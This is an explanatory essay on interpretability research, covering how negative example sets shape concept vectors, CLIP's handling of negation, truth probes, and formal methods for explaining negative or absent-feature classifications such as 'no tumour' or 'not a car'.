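In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of taking examples from different image collections. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They trained vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal.

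The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, though a table in the same paper gives 0.087. Among five randomly chosen examples, "ceiling" had the highest similarity at 0.267, while "rock" had −0.024. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the vectors for "rock" were no more similar than we would expect by chance.

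Given one picture with the concept and one without, the detectors ranked the one with the concept higher about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal, so poor detectors weren't the explanation. Very different directions can each work well on their own test, as with cars and trucks.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differed because the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. However, changing the collection replaced the positive examples as well as the negatives. Rocks may look different in the two collections, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference was due to the negative sets.

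In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues twice drew 30 positive and 30 negative pictures for "stripe" at random from the same collection, and the two resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.73. They are much closer than the vectors in the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal, which suggests that the choice of collection matters more than random sampling within it. This comparison is rough, though, because the networks and concepts were different. An experiment that kept the positive examples fixed and changed only the source of the negatives would be more informative. Nicolson and colleagues did this, but only with two negative sets for one medical classifier.

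### Ways around the negative set

One solution is to use specific alternatives as negatives instead of random pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* calls the result a relative concept vector. To find a direction for stripes among striped, dotted and meshed textures, an analyst uses the dotted and meshed pictures as negatives. Within this set of three textures, "not striped" means exactly "dotted or meshed". For "car" in the example classifier, the analyst would still have to decide how many trucks, bicycles and dogs to include.

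A relative vector suits a question such as "Why a car rather than a truck?" because it leaves out the features that cars and trucks share. For the same reason, it can't be used to determine whether a picture shows either one. The detector trained with trucks as negative examples gave the tortoise the same score as a car because it only measured whether a picture was more like a car than a truck.

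Another option is to use no negatives. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* describes how Nejadgholi and others, who studied classifiers of abusive language, averaged the activations of the positive examples alone to reduce the influence of random negatives. The resulting vector starts at the point where every activation is zero, so it is the same as a difference of means whose negatives average (0, 0).

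In the car example, this gives (4, 3), the same vector as with random images, but only because the random images average (0, 0). Suppose we added 10 to the first activation of every picture and adjusted the next layer to cancel the change. The network would produce the same outputs, and the difference between cars and random images would still be (4, 3). But the average for cars would become (14, 3), and the average for trucks (14, 0). The cosine between these averages would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, even though cars and trucks would be no more alike.

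Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the vector with a region that can have a curved boundary or several separate parts. They point out that a network can separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows without putting the striped animals on one side of a flat boundary. For example, if tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), the striped animals and the others both average (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction. A region can still contain the tigers and zebras without including anything between them.

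Crabbé and van der Schaar build the region by measuring how close a picture's activations are, on average, to those of the positive examples and to those of the negatives. In the basic version, the picture belongs to the region if it is closer to the positives. They report the fraction of a class's pictures that fall inside the region instead of a TCAV score.

This method solves the problem of the flat boundary but not that of the negative set. If the negatives are random images clustered around (0, 0), a truck at (4, 0) is 3 units from the cars and 4 from the negatives, so it still counts as a car. The method has one advantage for pictures that resemble neither set. Their closeness to the positives minus their closeness to the negatives is almost zero, which an analyst could take as a sign that the examples provide little information about them. The analyst loses this sign once the method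 has classified every picture as inside or outside the region.

Kim and colleagues use text instead of collecting pictures. Their method, CounTEX, relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and places matching images and captions close together. To find the direction for "striped", CounTEX takes CLIP's vector for "A photo of striped object" and subtracts the vector for the neutral phrase "A photo of object". Small networks translate between CLIP's vectors and the activations of the classifier being studied.

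CounTEX then searches for the mixture of concepts that would change the classifier's answer. In one case, a classifier had labeled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and CounTEX returned a change that added "water" and removed "field". When the researchers edited the background to show water, the classifier labeled the image correctly.

Building the vector from phrases instead of pictures gives everyone the same vector for the same words, which removes the variation between samples. The neutral phrase still acts as the negative set, though, and its meaning is hard to pin down. CLIP learned from captioned images, so its vector for "A photo of object" depends on which images people captioned that way, and it probably isn't an average of all objects. Replacing the neutral phrase with "A photo of a truck" would give a different direction, just as changing the negative pictures would.

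### Putting "not a car" into words

Models like CLIP are bad at negation, so we can't rely on them to find negative examples by searching for "not a car", although that would be simpler. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that these models frequently fail to distinguish a negated description from an affirmative one. It attributes this partly to the training data, citing an estimate by Park and others that at most 0.7% of the captions contain a negation. This isn't surprising, since people seldom mention what isn't in a photograph when they caption it.

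*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced a test called NegBench. The researchers started with the objects in an image and had a language model propose others that were not in it. If a dataset had no object labels, they used a detection program to check that the proposed objects were missing. They then wrote captions that mention both present and missing objects, such as "a street with a bus but no car" (an invented example).

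NegBench has two tasks. In the first, a model searches for images that contain one thing and lack another, and is scored on its top five results. In the second, it picks the right caption for an image from several that differ only in what they affirm or deny. A model that only matches nouns would do badly at the second task, because "a bus but no car" and "a car but no bus" contain the same nouns. A language model chose the missing objects, so the test probably covers things people might expect to see, as in conversational negation, more than the full range of things an image lacks.

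CLIP responds to negation to some extent. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced which parts of CLIP's text processing respond to it, using a test of whether captions correctly state that something is present or absent, but warned that this test is a limited measure of linguistic understanding. Most attempts to improve how CLIP handles negation retrain its text component on altered or negated captions. *Not Just What's There* argues that this may damage what the model has already learned, so it leaves CLIP unchanged and adds separate components for negation.

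*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates whether CLIP already has a direction for negation, so that moving a text's vector along it would negate the text. The researchers looked for this direction in three versions of CLIP, using simple sentences with negations worded in various ways by a language model. They found that the middle layers of the text encoder represent negation better than the early or late ones.

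There is a good reason why a fixed direction wouldn't work at the very end of the process. CLIP scores an image against a text by taking the dot product of their vectors. Write x for an image of a car, and c, d and n for the vectors for "car", "dog" and the negation direction. If we ignore any rescaling of the vectors, the scores are:

score for "no car" = x·(c + n) = x·c + x·n

score for "no dog" = x·(d + n) = x·d + x·n

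The term x·n is the same in both scores, so it can't affect which is higher. For an image of a car, x·c is greater than x·d, so the image matches "no car" better than "no dog", which is backwards. If we shift the vectors at a middle layer instead, the later layers can still process the shift differently depending on the noun, so this objection doesn't apply.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) treats a concept as a region instead of a point. CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere with many dimensions. *SpaceVLM* reports that images of the same CIFAR-100 class form tight clusters on this sphere, and so do images and the matching text "A photo of a <class>". If the clusters are far enough apart, a single cosine cutoff can separate images of dogs from everything else.

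On this approach, "not a car" is everything on the sphere outside the region for "car". This avoids the error with the fixed direction, because an image of a car is inside the "car" region and so can't count as "not a car". But the area outside that region is so large that a search for "not a car" alone could return almost anything. A search for "a street with no car" is much more useful, because "street" limits the results to streets and "no car" only has to exclude the ones with cars.

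The clusters are encouraging, but each CIFAR-100 image has only one class label. An image of a street with a small car in it may be far from the "car" cluster and close to the "street" cluster. A simple cutoff would then wrongly label the image as having no car. People are likely to specify "no car" for this kind of photograph.

### What counts as "not true"

The same problem arises when researchers study whether a language model represents a statement as true. They train a detector, usually called a probe, on the model's activations, with true statements as positives. The negatives might be only false statements, or they might also include statements about places that don't exist, which aren't true either.

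Even false statements come in several kinds. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) creates them by adding "not", by changing a number (humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes) or by substituting a fact (Berlin is the capital of France). If every false statement contained "not" and no true one did, a probe could separate the two just by detecting that word.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using both affirmative and negated sentences. Its true statements about the locations of cities include 1,392 affirmative and 1,376 negated sentences, and its false ones include 1,358 affirmative and 1,374 negated sentences. The word "not" is therefore almost equally common in true and false statements and doesn't help distinguish them.

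The study also includes statements that it counts as neither true nor false. Some are about well-known fictional places, such as SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom. Others are about places with invented names that the model has presumably never encountered. For its probes, the study also uses random numbers in place of activations, as an equivalent of static. The researchers used all of these to test how stable a model's judgements of truth are, both in its activations and in its answers to prompts. They found that stability is associated with familiarity.

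The car example shows why unfamiliar names could distort a probe. Suppose the first activation now responds to familiar names and the second to truth, with true statements at (4, 3), false ones at (4, 0) and statements about invented places at (0, 0). A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones gets the direction (0, 3), which represents only truth. A probe trained with invented places as its negatives gets (4, 3), which mostly represents familiarity. It would give a false statement about a real city a score of 3.2, above its cutoff of 2.5, and classify it as true.

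Invented names also have to look realistic, or a probe might just learn to recognise odd spelling. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that learned which letters tend to follow one another in real names and generated new names from those patterns. The researchers removed any that matched existing names or English words. They acknowledge that some of the remaining names may have appeared in a model's training data, which nobody outside the companies that built the models can fully check.

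## Explaining a negative verdict or a missing feature

A classifier's answer can be negative. For example, a program that checks brain scans may return "tumour" or "no tumour". We can explain "tumour" by outlining the tumour. If the answer is "no tumour", there is nothing to outline, but a doctor may well want a reason before sending the patient home.

### Halpern's definition of explanation

Joseph Halpern published a new version of his and Judea Pearl's definition of explanation in 2016. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that it applies to "no tumour" as well as to "tumour". On this definition, an explanation of a verdict is a group of pixels with their values, and it is relative to a set of images, which Halpern calls contexts. It has to meet three conditions:

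- Sufficiency: if we give these pixels these values in any image in the set, the classifier returns the same verdict.
- Necessity: in every image in the set that already has these pixel values and this verdict, at least one of the pixels belongs to a group, with no superfluous members, that we could change to get a different verdict.
- Minimality: no smaller part of the explanation would do.

At least one image in the set must also have these pixel values and this verdict.

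The necessity condition mentions a group because changing one pixel often makes no difference. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a three-voter election in which a candidate needs only one vote to win. If A and C both vote for the candidate, the candidate would have won without A's vote. A's vote still explains the victory because it was enough to guarantee it, and changing both votes would have reversed the result.

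Few explanations of real classifiers hold in every image, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, which have two scores. The score β is the probability that the explanation is sufficient in an image from the set. The score α is the probability that it meets the necessity condition in an image that has the pixel values and the verdict.

An explanation of "no tumour" is therefore a group of pixels whose values almost always produce "no tumour". It must also be possible to get "tumour" by changing at least one of these pixels, usually along with others.

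### How one pixel can explain a healthy scan

Because brain tumours are rare, some useless explanations score well. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a single pixel from a healthy scan, at a spot where another patient has a tumour. Almost all scans get the verdict "no tumour", including those in which this pixel has its healthy value, so β is high. Changing the pixel and its neighbours to match the other patient's tumour would typically change the verdict to "tumour", so α is high too. But nobody would accept one healthy pixel as a reason to believe that the whole brain is free of tumours.

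Their remedy is to take the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and to require scores very close to 1. To see how this works, suppose that tumours occur at six sites in the brain, equally often and never at two sites at once. Suppose also that the classifier is always right, that healthy values throughout a site rule out a tumour there, and that a single healthy pixel rules out nothing. If 0.1% of the general population and 30% of the suspected patients have a tumour (both figures are invented), β is as follows:

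| Pixels in the explanation | General population | Suspected patients |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.9990 | 0.70 |
| One whole site | 0.9992 | 0.75 |
| Five sites | 0.9998 | 0.95 |
| All six sites | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.99, one pixel is enough to explain a negative verdict in the general population, but all six sites are needed among the suspected patients. A threshold of 0.9999 would also exclude the single pixel in the general population, but the probabilities for good and bad explanations would then differ by less than a thousandth, and estimating them that precisely would take a huge number of scans.

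Choosing the contexts is much like choosing the domain of a complement. The single pixel looks like a good explanation only because the general population contains so few of the scans it fails to rule out.

An explanation that covers every possible site may be too long to be useful. A radiologist would more likely point to the most suspicious areas and explain why they aren't tumours. Chockler and Halpern suggest imitating this by lowering the threshold for β, so that the explanation covers fewer sites. I don't think this quite works, because β depends on where other patients have tumours. If this patient has a strange shadow in an unusual place, the explanation might leave it out. They also suggest using only contexts in which the unsuspicious areas are white or another neutral colour. That would direct the explanation to the shadow, but somebody would have to identify the suspicious areas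 first.

Knowledge about tumours can shorten the explanation further. If tumours in the image are always at least 10 millimetres across, a grid of pixels 5 millimetres apart, none of which could be part of a tumour, is enough to show that there isn't one. Chockler and Halpern call this grid a "net". It's a less natural explanation than a radiologist's, but it covers the whole brain with relatively few pixels.

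### Why ranking the pixels fails

Finding an explanation that meets Halpern's definition exactly would take far too long, so programs approximate it by ranking the pixels. One such program is ReX, which Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues describe in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026). ReX divides an image into four parts and covers different combinations of them, usually with black. It keeps the combinations that still get the original label, divides their uncovered parts further, and repeats the process from different starting divisions. The pixels most often left uncovered in these combinations rank highest, and ReX builds its explanation from them.

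Covering parts of the image helps explain the label "tumour" because the classifier usually gives that label only while the tumour is visible. It gives the label "no tumour" almost regardless of what we cover. Chockler and Halpern point out that a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so all pixels are equally important and there is no obvious way to rank them. If the classifier also labels a completely black image "no tumour", the smallest group of pixels that is enough for the label is empty.

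Chockler and Halpern's 2024 claim that no existing tool could explain absences was perhaps slightly too strong, since *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) had presented heat maps for scans in which a model found no nodules. The maps highlighted the corners and borders of the images, which the paper takes to mean that the model wasn't concentrating on anything inside. But the paper describes this pattern for healthy scans and for scans in which the model missed a nodule, so a doctor couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

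*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) later introduced nito, so there is now a tool designed to explain absence, at least for negative verdicts about solid tumours. Nito prepares a template from the classifier, a dataset and ReX explanations, then projects it onto each new scan. Because nito computes the template before it receives the scan, the template can't reflect anything unusual about that patient.

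Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues took a different approach in 2026, because they found explanations based on covering pixels less insightful for negative verdicts. They instead change a negative scan until the classifier calls it positive:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels positive, and look up its ReX explanation.
2. Choose a small rectangle in the negative scan, by default at the location of the abnormality in the positive one.
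3. Move the pixel values in the rectangle gradually towards values from the explanation, until the label changes.
4. If the label doesn't change within a set limit, try a larger rectangle.

They tried this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. They highlight results with fairly tight limits on how different the new image could look. Within those limits, their better version changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin pictures. Methods that use a second neural network to generate a new image also changed many labels, but often altered much more of the picture.

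The altered scan shows how small a change would make the classifier report a tumour at one location. It doesn't explain why the classifier found nothing anywhere else. But a doctor can choose the location, so repeating the process at each suspicious spot would be closer to what a radiologist does. Kelly and colleagues don't require the changes to look like a real disease, because their aim is to find out what the classifier responds to. They haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

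### Pertinent negatives

Doctors already explain some diagnoses by the symptoms the patient doesn't have. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the lack of chills and sputum makes flu more likely. Doctors call missing features like these "pertinent negatives".

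Dhurandhar and colleagues look for pertinent negatives by computer. Their method searches for the smallest addition to an input that changes the classifier's label. The search minimises a sum of penalties for the size of the addition, for how unnatural the result looks, and for keeping the original label. The last of these is

penalty = max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ)

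where κ is zero or a positive number that sets how clearly the new class has to win. In the example classifier, the car photograph has a logit of 3 for car and 2 for truck. With κ = 0, the penalty is 1. If adding a cargo bed raised the truck logit to 4 and left the others unchanged, the penalty would fall to 0, and the missing cargo bed would be a candidate for a pertinent negative. So part of the reason for "car" would be that the vehicle has no cargo bed.

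Nobody has to choose a foil for this method, because it finds whichever class takes the least change to reach. In one experiment, a network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered supplier but was for a risky type of goods. The method found that high risk was closer than low risk, and the pertinent negative was that the supplier wasn't on a list of forbidden parties. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that experts who reviewed explanations for 45 invoices accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases.

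Absence is much harder to define for a picture than for an invoice, where a supplier is either on a list or not. Dhurandhar and colleagues used white handwritten digits on a black background and treated black as the absence of anything. Their method could then add a short line that turned a 3 into a 5, or close the top of a 4 to make a 9.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, object that black pixels can carry meaning in ordinary photographs. If a black area, such as a tyre, affects the label, we can't tell whether the classifier is responding to something black or to something missing. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested that the most common or median pixel value in a colour image could count as absence, but then much of a grey car on a grey road would count as absent.

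Pertinent negatives also become less useful as the classes become less alike. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect them to help distinguish flu from pneumonia, but not a microwave from an aeroplane. A microwave lacks so many parts of an aeroplane that listing them would overwhelm the reader.

### How a neuron can respond to something missing

All of these methods treat the classifier as a whole. Hesse and colleagues instead study individual neurons, the units that compute a network's activations. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular picture, if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

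activation with the concept < activation without the concept

They also show how to construct such a neuron. It needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and something else that gives it a positive activation when the concept is missing. For example, a neuron could take the strength of "cabin" and subtract the strength of "cargo bed". Many networks then replace negative results with zero:

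| Picture | Cabin | Cargo bed | Difference | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Truck | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trailer | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In a picture with a cabin, adding a cargo bed lowers the activation from 3 to 1. In a picture of an empty street, adding one has no visible effect because the activation is already zero. Without a positive source, such as the cabin, a constant or an average over the previous layer, the activation would be zero with or without a cargo bed.

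Standard methods tend to miss this kind of neuron. Attribution methods, which measure how much each part of a picture contributes to an activation, would highlight the cabin in the car picture but can't highlight a cargo bed that isn't there. Feature visualisation, which searches for pictures that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, would find pictures with prominent cabins and no cargo beds. Those pictures also have no handlebars or dogs, so they wouldn't show that the cargo bed is the only absence that matters.

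Hesse and colleagues propose a simple change to each method. Non-target attribution explains the score for one class using pictures of other classes. If we explain the "car" score using a picture of a truck, the cargo bed can receive a negative contribution because it is in the picture. Feature visualisation through minimisation looks for the pictures that lower a neuron's activation most. It uses the value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so the trailer, at −2, would stand out from the empty street.

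They admit that neither technique is entirely new. Other researchers had already minimised activations and computed attributions for classes other than the predicted one, but hadn't used the results to explain absences.

### Tests on motion, coloured pixels and photographs

The first test used a hand-built network, so the researchers knew what it encoded. They based it on a model of how flies detect movement. An approaching predator seems to grow, which causes movement in several directions at once. It therefore helps to have neurons that respond to rightward movement only when there is no leftward movement. One output of the network subtracted leftward from rightward movement, and the other averaged the two. For the subtracting output, the standard methods showed only rightward movement. The modified methods also showed that leftward movement lowers the output.

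Networks can learn this kind of subtraction too. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a picture contained a green pixel among about ten pixels of other colours. For the "no green pixel" output, the network learned a negative weight from a green detector and a positive weight from a detector of red and blue. Standard attribution for that output highlighted only the red and blue pixels. They also tried a method that swaps parts of two pictures to change the label. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but couldn't show whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both.

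For a more realistic test, they used networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. They examined channels, each of which applies one detector across the whole image. For each channel in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly and pasted a small square from another photograph into a corner. These were the average activations:

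| Pasted square | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the most activating squares | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the least activating squares | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random square reduced the activation slightly, perhaps because it covered part of the photograph or looked out of place. The least activating squares reduced it far more, and their effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons of a vision transformer.

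Nearly every channel passes this test, which isn't surprising because the researchers chose the squares that produced the lowest activations. The test mainly confirms that the effect carries over to other photographs. Their definition of a concept also requires only that the squares affect the neuron in the same way, not that they share anything people would recognise. The numbers show that suppression is common, but they don't show that thousands of channels encode absences as specific as "no cargo bed".

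Some of the examples are specific, though. One channel that was important for recognising Border Collies had a low activation for pieces of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Hesse and colleagues noticed that when a channel responds to one class, features of similar classes often suppress it. But the researchers chose three of each channel's eight least activating squares by hand to make the pattern clearer, and the full sets for two of the channels show several different things.

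Suppression also affects the final label, though less than one of their results suggests. For each photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted the eight squares that activated it least around the border. The label changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random squares. But a square showing part of a Leonberger can both suppress a "Border Collie" channel and activate a "Leonberger" channel. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the label changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random squares. Most of the original effect therefore seems to come from evidence the squares added for other classes.

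### When a missing sticker suggests cancer

A classifier can also learn to rely on the absence of an irrelevant feature. In ISIC, a collection of pictures of skin lesions, harmless lesions often appear beside colourful patches. A network trained on these pictures may learn that a patch means "benign", and may also learn that no patch means "malignant".

Hesse and colleagues exaggerated the problem by adding artificial patches to every benign training picture and to none of the malignant ones. When tested on pictures without patches, a network trained on this set called almost all of them malignant, so it classified 99% of the malignant pictures correctly but only 4% of the benign ones.

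A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" score. Hesse and colleagues added a penalty for any contribution, positive or negative, to the "malignant" score. They tested each version on balanced sets with the patches in different places:

| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
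| Penalty on "benign" | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 89% | 81% | 59% |

Each penalty helps, and using both helps more. On pictures without patches, the network trained with both penalties was as accurate as one trained on pictures without the bias, and the researchers conclude that they had removed the bias. I think that goes too far, because this network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without patches but only 43% of those with them. A patch still made it miss about half of the cancers it would otherwise have found.

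Because softmax uses only the difference between the two scores, a patch can favour "benign" either by raising that score or by lowering the one for "malignant". If the penalty applies to only one score, the network can still use the same shortcut through the other. A penalty on the difference would presumably have covered both.

### "Not" in the labels of neurons

Researchers also use "not" when they describe neurons in words, but it can mean something different there. Hesse and colleagues discuss a 2020 method by Mu and Andreas that marks the areas of each picture where a neuron is strongly active and compares them with areas people have labelled with concepts. It then searches for the combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matches the active areas.

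Suppose a neuron is active in 100 places, all of them car wheels, and the collection also contains 100 truck wheels. A description's score is the number of places where the description applies and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. "Wheel" scores 100/200, or 0.5, while "wheel and not truck" scores 100/100, or 1, so the method would select the description with "not".

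But the neuron might respond to shiny hubcaps, which these trucks don't have. The description would then be accurate about where the neuron is active in this collection, but adding a truck to the picture wouldn't lower its activation, so the neuron wouldn't encode the absence of trucks.

Hesse and colleagues checked this in their ImageNet test. For channels whose description contained a "not", they pasted in squares showing the concept that followed it. The average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random squares, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 for both. The concepts suppressed activation practically no more than random squares did. We therefore can't use these descriptions to find out which absences a neuron depends on, although this doesn't make them wrong.

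### Testing an absence by adding what is missing

Hesse and colleagues give the example of a network that may recognise an Irish setter in a photograph partly because the dog lacks a Sussex spaniel's snout. We can test this by pasting a spaniel's snout into the photograph. If the "Irish setter" score falls more than it does when we paste in a random square of the same size, the absence of a spaniel's snout was part of the reason for the label.

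Testing a feature by removing it is harder, because whatever fills the space may also affect the score. Adding a feature has a similar problem, since it covers part of the original picture, but we can compare its effect with that of the random square.

"No tumour" is harder to test than "no spaniel snout" because a tumour could be in many places and look different in each. The search is still limited to one kind of thing in one organ, and a minimum tumour size lets a finite net of pixels cover the whole area.

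"Not a car" is open-ended when it means everything else a photograph could show. To test whether a classifier chose "car" because everything else was missing, we would have to add a tram, a wedding, a teapot and so on without end. Many of these tests would be uninformative, because a wedding large enough to change the label might also hide the car. Some alternatives, such as a blank frame, can't be added without removing the car.

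The missing cargo bed is a much better reason for "car", because anyone with an image editor can add one and check whether the label changes. If it changes to "truck", the test also shows that the missing cargo bed helped rule out "truck".

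## Whether explanations of a class and of its complement are compatible

If adding a cargo bed to a photograph changes its label from "car" to "truck", the label depended on the absence of a cargo bed. But that absence doesn't guarantee the label "car", because a picture of a dog has no cargo bed either. Computer scientists who study formal explanations define both ideas. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that we could change to get a different label. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the label. Neither set includes superfluous features.

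Both definitions rely on the complement. Guaranteeing "car" means ruling out everything that isn't a car, and a change away from "car" can lead to anything that isn't one. If an explanation of "car" and an explanation of "not a car" both fit the same picture, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Features that guarantee a label and features that change it

Write κ(x) for the label a classifier gives to an input x. In *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, a set E of feature values taken from x is an abductive explanation of κ(x) if it meets two conditions:

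- Every input y that has the values in E gets the same label, so κ(y) = κ(x).
- No smaller part of E meets the first condition.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) also gives the standard definition of a contrastive explanation, which is a set of features such that some input y agrees with x on all other features but has κ(y) ≠ κ(x). Again, no smaller set may have this property.

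Suppose a simple program labels vehicles using three yes-or-no features. If a picture shows neither a windscreen nor doors, the label is "bicycle". Otherwise, the label is "truck" if there is a cargo bed and "car" if there isn't. For a photograph with a windscreen, doors and no cargo bed, these are all the explanations of "car":

| Kind | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | windscreen, no cargo bed | doors, no cargo bed |
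| Contrastive | no cargo bed | windscreen, doors |

Changing the cargo bed changes the label to "truck", while removing both the windscreen and the doors changes it to "bicycle". Both count as contrastive explanations because the definition requires only that the new label isn't "car". The definition therefore uses the complement without describing it. Someone who wanted to know why the label wasn't "truck" would need only the first explanation, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from the second.

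Each abductive explanation in the table shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation, as is always the case. If an abductive and a contrastive explanation shared no features, we could make the contrastive change without altering the features that guarantee the label, and the label would have to both change and stay the same.

Conversely, any set of features that overlaps with every contrastive explanation guarantees the label. If it didn't, some change to the other features would alter the label, so those features would include a contrastive explanation that the set misses. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, known as minimal hitting sets, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped.

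This duality lets one search find both kinds of explanation. At each step, the search picks a set of features that overlaps with every contrastive explanation found so far. If fixing that set guarantees the label, the search removes any unnecessary features and records an abductive explanation. If it doesn't, the features outside the set must contain a new contrastive explanation. In the example, the search might first find "no cargo bed", then try keeping only that feature fixed. Removing the windscreen and doors would still give "bicycle", so the search would find the second contrastive explanation. It would then find the two abductive ones and stop.

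### Why two guarantees cannot conflict

Joint coherence requires that no possible input fit explanations of two different labels. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* illustrates a violation with a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs, then a platypus, which does both, fits both explanations.

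Abductive explanations satisfy joint coherence if their guarantees hold for every possible input. Suppose E guarantees "car" and E′ guarantees "not a car". If a possible picture fit both, its label would have to be "car" and also something other than "car". The classifier gives each picture only one label, so no possible picture fits both.

The proof doesn't require non-cars to have anything in common, so it works even when category coherence is low. It does require a domain, which determines which inputs count as possible. Suppose a classifier returns "not a car" whenever an input has no windscreen. If everything in the domain that has a windscreen also has wheels, then "no wheels" guarantees "not a car". It meets the definition of an abductive explanation even though the classifier doesn't use wheels. If we add motorboats to the domain, the guarantee fails, since many of them have a windscreen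 and no wheels.

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* deals with this problem by comparing how many possible inputs each explanation covers. "No windscreen" covers everything that "no wheels" covers, and also bicycles, so the method keeps "no windscreen" and discards "no wheels". This can greatly shorten the list of explanations but makes them harder to compute.

Even the ordinary guarantee is hard to check. If we can't analyse how a classifier works, we have to try every combination of values for the features that an explanation leaves open. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, and photographs have far more. A common shortcut is to check only a sample.

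### The powerful red car

The paper's example of what can go wrong is the one from the first section, in which "high power" explains why one second-hand car is expensive, "red" explains why another isn't, and a powerful red car fits both explanations. These are the four cars in the sample:

| Car | Engine power | Colour | Equipment | Expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | white | high | yes |
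| 2 | high | white | medium | yes |
| 3 | medium | red | low | no |
| 4 | high | blue | low | yes |

These explanations are quick to check against the table, but a full guarantee would have to cover every combination of power, colour and equipment.

Either label the classifier could give a powerful red car would show that one of the explanations isn't a real guarantee, but nobody can tell from the table which one. The proof of joint coherence fails here because it assumes that both guarantees apply to the new car, when neither had to hold outside the sample.

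Discarding redundant explanations doesn't help, because both "high power" and "red" remain. All five sample-based kinds of explanation in the paper violate joint coherence.

The conflict in this table is easy to avoid, though. "Medium power" also explains why car 3 isn't expensive, and no car has both medium and high power. If the explainer (the method that produces the explanations) had returned "medium power" instead of "red", its explanations would have been jointly coherent. This suggests that a careful explainer might always find short explanations that don't conflict.

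### Four requirements that cannot all hold

Amgoud and colleagues proved that this isn't always possible. They showed that no sample-based explainer can always meet these four requirements:

- Feasibility: an explanation contains only features that the input actually has.
- Success: every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: explanations of different labels always disagree about at least one feature.
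- Irreducibility: removing any feature from an explanation would make it fit something in the sample with a different label.

Their proof is a table with three rows, which we can fill with vehicles:

| Picture | Cargo bed | Handlebars | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | truck |
| 2 | no | yes | bicycle |
| 3 | no | no | car |

The only irreducible explanation of "truck" is "cargo bed". "No handlebars" isn't enough, because the car has none either, and adding it to "cargo bed" is unnecessary. Likewise, the only irreducible explanation of "bicycle" is "handlebars". But a cargo bike has both handlebars and a cargo bed, so it fits both explanations, and neither class has another explanation to use instead.

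The car class makes the conflict unavoidable. Without it, "no handlebars" would explain "truck" and "handlebars" would explain "bicycle", and nothing could fit both. A third class can therefore make explanations of the other two conflict, even if nobody asked about that class.

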